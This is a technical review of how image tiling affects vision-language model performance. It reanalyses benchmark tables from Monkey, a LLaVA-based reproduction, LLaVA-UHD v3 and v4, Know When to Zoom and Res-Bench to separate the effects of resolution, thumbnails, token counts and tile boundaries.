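The title of the 2023 Monkey paper calls image resolution one of the "important things" for these models. Li and colleagues report that performance improves noticeably as the input grows, based mainly on versions of Monkey trained at different input sizes.

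| Input in pixels | Tiles | GQA (general questions) | TextVQA | DocVQA | DeepForm (forms) | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 896 × 896 | None | 55.2 | 44.7 | 53.9 | 11.4 | 32.7 |
| 672 × 672 | 4 | 59.6 | 67.3 | 66.4 | 31.3 | 35.9 |
| 784 × 784 | 4 | 59.8 | 67.5 | 66.5 | 38.9 | 35.5 |
| 896 × 896 | 4 | 60.7 | 67.6 | 66.5 | 40.6 | 36.1 |
| 896 × 1,344 | 6 | 61.1 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 42.3 | 39.6 |
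| 1,344 × 896 | 6 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 64.5 | 41.4 | 35.7 |

The version in the first row encodes the whole picture in one pass, with the encoder's position codes stretched to cover the larger input. It scores 22.9 points lower on TextVQA than the four-tile version in the fourth row. Both receive pictures of the same size, so resolution can't explain the difference.

The encoder's training probably explains much of the difference. Monkey's encoder was trained on 448-pixel images, and tiling lets it keep working at that size. The whole-image version may also have received fewer visual tokens. Monkey uses 256 learned queries for each tile and for the thumbnail, or 1,280 tokens in total, while a single pass with the same resampler would produce only 256.

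The three square inputs with four tiles provide a cleaner test of resolution. These versions have the same number of adapters and run at nearly the same speed, so each probably cut the picture into four and enlarged the pieces to 448 pixels where necessary. If so, the number of tokens, the tile boundaries and the object's share of its tile stay the same, and only the detail changes.

Increasing the resolution from 672 to 896 pixels on a side, which is 78% more pixels, raised the DeepForm score by 9.3 points, but the GQA score by only 1.1 and the scores on the other three benchmarks by 0.1 to 0.3. At least in this range, the extra detail helped mainly with forms.

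If Monkey moved its 448-pixel sliding window over the smaller images without enlarging them, neighbouring tiles would have overlapped by up to 224 pixels, and the comparison would have varied the overlap as well as the detail.

The two six-tile versions have the same number of pixels, tiles and tokens, and differ only in whether the input is tall or wide. Their scores on InfoVQA are 3.9 points apart, more than the gain from any increase in the size of the square inputs. Infographics are often tall, so one of the two shapes probably distorts them more. Going from four tiles to six raises the InfoVQA score by 3.5 points with one shape and lowers it by 0.4 with the other.

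Li and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on TextVQA to the size of its images. They average about 950 by 811 pixels, so a larger input mostly enlarges them without adding detail.

### The reproduction with and without a thumbnail

*Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning* (Jacquin de Margerie, Roger and Rish, December 2025) rebuilt Monkey's tiling inside the LLaVA framework, using Monkey's training data for fine-tuning but a different encoder and language model. It compared a single resized image with 2 by 2 and 3 by 3 grids of tiles, and trained each grid with and without a thumbnail.

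| Grid | Thumbnail | ScienceQA-Image | GQA | TextVQA | MM-Vet (mixed skills) | LLaVA-Bench (open-ended) | POPE (object hallucination) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | – | 71.3 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 28.3 | 58.4 | 78.6 |
| 2 × 2 | No | 73.5 | 50.8 | 39.8 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 81.9 |
| 2 × 2 | Yes | 78.2 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 27.1 | 30.6 | 81.5 |
| 3 × 3 | No | 66.1 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 33.0 |
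| 3 × 3 | Yes | 80.2 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 77.0 |

The researchers conclude that the reproduction confirms the benefit of tiling for fine detail. The scores on ScienceQA-Image, a set of school science questions with pictures, partly support this. Without a thumbnail (a small copy of the picture), four tiles raised the score from 71.3 to 73.5, but nine tiles lowered it to 66.1, even though they show the most detail. With a thumbnail, nine tiles did better than four. Whether more resolution helped or hurt therefore depended on the thumbnail, which adds no detail.

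The thumbnail mattered more with the finer grid. On GQA it added 3.4 points with four tiles and 15.3 with nine. This is consistent with the thumbnail making up for cut objects and lost layout, because the finer grid causes more of both. On POPE with four tiles, however, the thumbnail lowered the score by 0.3 points.

With nine tiles alone, the model's F1 score on POPE is only 33. Half of POPE's questions name an object that is in the picture, and F1 combines how many of these objects the model finds with how often its yes answers are right. A model that always said yes would score 67. If at least half of this model's yes answers were right, it found at most about a quarter of the objects. Many objects in ordinary photographs are larger than a ninth of the picture, so nine tiles would cut nearly all of those. Poor training could also have caused the failure, and separate scores for cut and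 whole objects would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

On TextVQA, all four tiled versions scored below the single image, even though tiling should help with reading text. Cut words are unlikely to be the main cause. With four tiles and no thumbnail, the model lost a quarter of its single-image score. If a typical answer takes up a tenth of the picture's width and 3% of its height, the boundaries of a 2 by 2 grid would cut about 14% of answers. Even if the model got every cut answer wrong, that would explain only about half of the loss, and the extra detail from tiling should have offset some of it.

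The versions with a thumbnail show more directly that something else went wrong. They receive the whole picture at low resolution, much as the single-image model does, plus the tiles. Yet the 2 by 2 version scored 3.0 points lower than the single-image model on TextVQA and 27.8 points lower on LLaVA-Bench. Missing information can't explain this, so the model must have used the thumbnail less well with the tiles present or learned less from its training. The reproduction simply concatenates the tokens of all the pieces, which Jacquin de Margerie and colleagues suspect is part of the problem. NVLM's large gain from numbering its tiles suggests that they may be right.

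Jo and colleagues cut each page into four tiles and sent them as separate images, without an overview. This did worse than sending the full page with the same number of tokens, at every token budget and on both of their benchmarks. A shortage of tokens therefore can't explain the difference, but it could come from text cut at tile boundaries, the missing overview, or the model treating the tiles as unrelated images.

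### LLaVA-UHD v3 and v4 reach opposite results

Two papers from the same line of research compared tiled encoding with whole-image encoding on general benchmarks. In 2025, *LLaVA-UHD v3* reported an average score of 69.6 for whole-image encoding and 67.5 for tiled encoding. In May 2026, *LLaVA-UHD v4* reported higher scores for tiled encoding in every comparison, by 0.5 to 1.7 points in the main ones. Each paper trained a pair of models for this comparison, starting from the SigLIP 2 encoder.

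| | LLaVA-UHD v3 | LLaVA-UHD v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Qwen2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
| Training examples | About 5.2 million | 4 or 8 million; 16 million in one further test |
| First training stage | Tiled model receives thumbnails only | No such difference described |
| Limit on picture size | About 1,008 × 1,008 pixels | A set number of 448 × 448 areas |
| Thumbnail for the tiled model | Yes | Yes |
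| Visual tokens | Up to a ninth more for the tiled model | Same budget for both |
| General benchmarks | Whole-image encoding ahead by 2.1 | Tiled encoding ahead by 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Spatial test | ShapeGrid | None |

In the v3 comparison, the tiled model did worse despite having more tokens, so a smaller token budget does not explain the result. Nine tiles and a thumbnail give the language model ten pieces' worth of tokens, while the whole image gives it nine.

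The unequal first stage is a better candidate explanation, because it gave the v3 tiled model much less practice with tiles, as described in the section on ShapeGrid. The amount of training could also matter. In the v4 experiments, going from 4 to 8 million examples raised the tiled model's average by 2.4 to 2.7 points, more than the gap between the two kinds of encoding in either paper's main comparison.

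The comparison between tiled and whole-image encoding also depends on whether the average includes OCRBench, which tests reading. OCRBench is one of the eight benchmarks in the v4 average, and tiling has its largest and steadiest lead on it. The table shows tiled encoding's lead, with negative numbers where whole-image encoding was ahead. Compression is the number of encoder patches per visual token.

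| Encoder and compression | Training examples | OCRBench | All eight benchmarks | Without OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, 4× | 4 million | +4.4 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| SigLIP 2, 4× | 8 million | +3.6 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| SigLIP 2, 16× | 4 million | +5.5 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| SigLIP 2, 16× | 8 million | +5.5 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| MoonViT, 16× | 8 million | +4.2 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| MoonViT, 16× | 16 million | +6.1 | +1.4 | +0.6 |
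| SigLIP 2, 16×, four times the tile limit | 8 million | +7.6 | +2.2 | +1.5 |

At 4 million examples, tiling's lead over whole-image encoding comes entirely from reading tasks. At 8 million, some of the lead remains without those tasks, but it sometimes depends on a single benchmark. With 4× compression, tiling gained 7.0 points on HallusionBench, and without that benchmark whole-image encoding would be ahead by 0.2. With MoonViT and 16 million examples, the remaining lead depends on a gain of 4.7 points on MMMU. Each figure comes from a single pair of models, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

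There is mixed evidence that tiled models catch up once they have enough training. The v3 results fit this explanation, since those models saw about 5 million examples, closer to the smaller v4 setting, where tiling had no lead outside reading. But in the MoonViT results, doubling the examples from 8 to 16 million reduced tiling's lead outside OCRBench from 0.9 to 0.6 points.

MoonViT's developers trained it on images at their original size and shape, so it should be better prepared for whole images than SigLIP 2. Tiling still outperformed whole-image input, which makes the result harder to attribute to an encoder's lack of training on large inputs. That explanation fits Monkey's stretched encoder much better.

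*LLaVA-UHD v4* attributes the advantage to locality. It proposes that an encoder that processes one tile at a time focuses on fine patterns such as letters, whereas in a whole image local details compete with everything else. The paper doesn't test this directly. The lead on OCRBench is consistent with this explanation but could have a simpler cause in how the two models process small images.

The whole-image model shrinks pictures above its limit and may leave smaller ones at their original size, while LLaVA-UHD's original scheme enlarges small tiles to the encoder's limit. OCRBench contains many small crops of single words. A crop of 128 by 48 pixels contains 24 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which 16-fold compression would reduce to one or two tokens. The same word would get dozens of tokens if it were enlarged to fill a tile. If the v4 models differ in this way, part of tiling's lead in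 reading comes from enlargement. Comparing scores only on pictures that need several tiles would show whether this is the case.

The last row of the table shows that a finding about resolution can depend on the encoding. An experiment with these components would find that higher resolution gives a modest benefit with tiles and almost none without them. Raising the tile limit fourfold increased the tiled model's average from 70.6 to 71.0, while the whole-image model's average fell from 68.9 to 68.8. On OCRBench, the tiled model gained 2.4 points and the whole-image model gained 0.3.

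The two papers conflict less over cut objects and spatial relations, because only one of them tested spatial relations separately. The v4 results don't contradict the 11-point gap on ShapeGrid. *LLaVA-UHD v4* lists fragmentation at tile boundaries as a limitation and notes that the model relies mainly on the thumbnail to connect the pieces. Tiles can make a model better at reading small print but worse at relating one tile to another, and an average of mostly general benchmarks would hardly show that decline.

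### Tiles that restore no pixels

Online services often shrink a large photograph before the model sees it, so sending the photograph in pieces can keep pixels that would otherwise be lost. *Know When to Zoom* (November 2026) found that tiles helped Claude models even when no pixels would have been lost. The researchers took questions from three benchmarks and sent each photograph twice, first whole and then as an overview followed by tiles.

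Claude receives photographs unchanged up to certain limits, including 2,576 pixels on the long side. The photographs for 304 of the questions were within these limits. The researchers split each of these photographs into four tiles, because they used nine only from 4,000 pixels upwards. The overview was also at full size, so the model received the original photograph plus four pieces of it.

| Photographs | Questions | Gain for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Gain for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
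|---|---|---|---|
| Received at full size | 304 | 12.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Shrunk by the service | 297 | 16.8 points | 17.2 points |

In the first row, an object has the same number of pixels in its tile as in the full photograph, so sharper detail can't explain the gain. Most of Haiku's benefit from tiling seems unrelated to lost pixels, while recovering pixels appears to matter more for Sonnet. But the two rows contain different questions, so the difference between them is only a rough guide.

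The two remaining explanations for the 304 photographs are that the object fills more of a tile, as the researchers propose, and that the model receives it twice. Sending the full photograph twice would have helped to distinguish them. Jo and colleagues included such a control for documents and found that repeating pages helped less than enlarging them, but they used a different model and different questions.

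The results for Google's Gemini models show that the number of tokens isn't decisive either. The highest image setting, which doubles the token limit for a photograph, raised accuracy by 5.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.7 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while tiles raised it by 12.0 and 12.5. In a two-step zoom, the model first picks the part of the photograph that matters, then receives a crop of that part along with the overview. This did at least as well as tiles with about 40% of their tokens.

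The experiment also removes most of the harm that tiling can do, because each tile overlaps its neighbours by a tenth. In a photograph 2,000 pixels wide, the shared strip is about 105 pixels wide. On V\*, the only one of the three benchmarks that marks the objects, the typical target is only 36 pixels across its shorter side. Nearly every target of that size is whole in at least one tile, and all are whole in the overview. A model whose tiles don't overlap would get the same benefit from less background but would cut more objects.

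### Accuracy at twelve image sizes

If tile boundaries have a large effect, a tiled model's accuracy should rise and fall sharply as an image gets larger and its grid changes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built Monkey, provide data for checking this in *Res-Bench*, although they were studying robustness in general. They took 1,200 questions about large images, shrank each image to twelve sizes from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side, and tested eight models.

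They measure instability by adding up the changes in accuracy from one size to the next, ignoring whether each is a rise or a fall:

$$\text{ACE} = \sum_{i=1}^{11} \left| \text{Acc}_{i+1} - \text{Acc}_{i} \right|$$

By this measure, the models with tiles are generally steadier than those without, and the researchers conclude that tiling makes a model more robust but limits its peak accuracy. However, the sum also penalises steady improvement. A model whose accuracy rose smoothly from 30% to 60% would score 30 points, the same as one whose accuracy swung back and forth by a total of 30 points. The last column of the table adds up only the falls, which is a better check for jumps.

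| Model | Uses tiles | 112 pixels (%) | 448 pixels (%) | 896 pixels (%) | 1,344 pixels (%) | All changes (points) | Falls only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | No | 36.2 | 53.2 | 59.8 | 59.9 | 29.9 | 3.1 |
| Kimi-VL | No | 36.9 | 51.2 | 56.8 | 57.3 | 22.6 | 1.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Yes | 42.0 | 51.5 | 53.7 | 53.8 | 15.9 | 2.1 |
| InternVL2.5 | Yes | 40.3 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 55.6 | 17.0 | 0.9 |
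| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Yes | 36.3 | 50.3 | 55.1 | 58.5 | 22.2 | 0.0 |

MiniCPM-o 2.6 never lost accuracy as the images got larger, but it looks less stable than LLaVA-OneVision when gains are counted as well as losses. The drops in accuracy are small in every model, and Qwen2.5-VL, which has no tile boundaries, has the largest total drop. Accuracy doesn't rise steadily with image size in most of these models, but that isn't evidence that tiles do harm.

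A separate comparison of encoders in *LLaVA-UHD v3* supports the same conclusion. With Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, the average over six benchmarks was 66.0 at 512 pixels, 66.7 at 768 and 66.3 at 1,024. With MoonViT, the averages were 66.3, 67.1 and 66.9. Both encoders processed whole images.

Tile boundaries could still affect answers in *Res-Bench* without changing its averages much, because some answers could become wrong while others became right. The pictures have many shapes, so they change grids at different sizes, and an object that one grid cuts may be whole in the next. InternVL2.5 also keeps the same grid for most pictures as their size changes. *Know When to Zoom* cites work in which small resizes that changed the tiling turned right answers into wrong ones. Only comparing individual answers can show such changes.

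Tiling may also look robust at small sizes because the tiling model uses more tokens for a small picture. InternVL2.5 enlarges a 112-pixel picture to fill at least one tile and gives it at least 256 tokens. Qwen2.5-VL uses one token for each 28-pixel square, so the same picture gets at most 16 tokens unless other software enlarges it first. InternVL2.5's lead of 4.1 points at this size may therefore come from the enlargement.

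*Res-Bench* also tests the effect of adding tokens without adding detail or enlarging anything. The researchers padded small pictures with blank space and gave them to a model whose unpadded scores match those of Qwen2.5-VL. Padding 448-pixel pictures to 896 pixels raised accuracy from 53.2% to 55.3%, but padding them to 1,344 pixels lowered it to 52.5%. Padding 224-pixel pictures never changed accuracy by more than 1.1 points. Blank tokens therefore had a small effect, whereas Jo and colleagues found a consistent gain when the extra tokens covered the page itself.

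### What each comparison held fixed

None of these comparisons changes only the tile boundaries. An experiment could do so by training a whole-image encoder twice on the same data, once normally and once with attention blocked between the cells of a grid. Both versions would have the same pixels, tokens and position codes, and neither would need a thumbnail.

| Comparison | Changed on purpose | Held fixed | Also changed |
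|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Monkey with four tiles at 672 to 896 pixels | Detail | Tile count, visual tokens, training data | Overlap, if the window slid without enlargement |
| Li and colleagues, Monkey with and without tiles at 896 pixels | Encoding | Picture size, training data | Thumbnail, match with the encoder's training, probably visual tokens |
| Jacquin de Margerie and colleagues | Grid and thumbnail | Encoder, language model, training data | Detail, visual tokens, boundaries, object's share of a tile |
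| *LLaVA-UHD v3*, general benchmarks | Encoding | Components, training data, limit on picture size | First-stage input, thumbnail, visual tokens by up to a ninth |
| *LLaVA-UHD v4* | Encoding | Components, training data, token budget | Thumbnail, possibly the enlargement of small pictures |
| *Know When to Zoom*, 304 photographs at full size | Adding tiles | Model, questions, pixels per object | Visual tokens, number of copies, background around the object |
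| Jo and colleagues, two-stage resizing | Detail or visual tokens, one at a time | Model, pages, the other of the two | Nothing that involves tiles |
| Jo and colleagues, four tiles or a full page | Cutting the page | Model, pages, visual tokens | View of the whole page, number of separate images |
| Zhao and colleagues, InternVL where the tile count stayed the same | Detail | Model, questions, visual tokens | Probably nothing |
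| Li and colleagues, *Res-Bench* at twelve sizes | Picture size | Model, questions | Detail; in some models also visual tokens and boundaries |
| Li and colleagues, *Res-Bench* with padding | Blank visual tokens | Model, questions, detail | Object's share of the picture |
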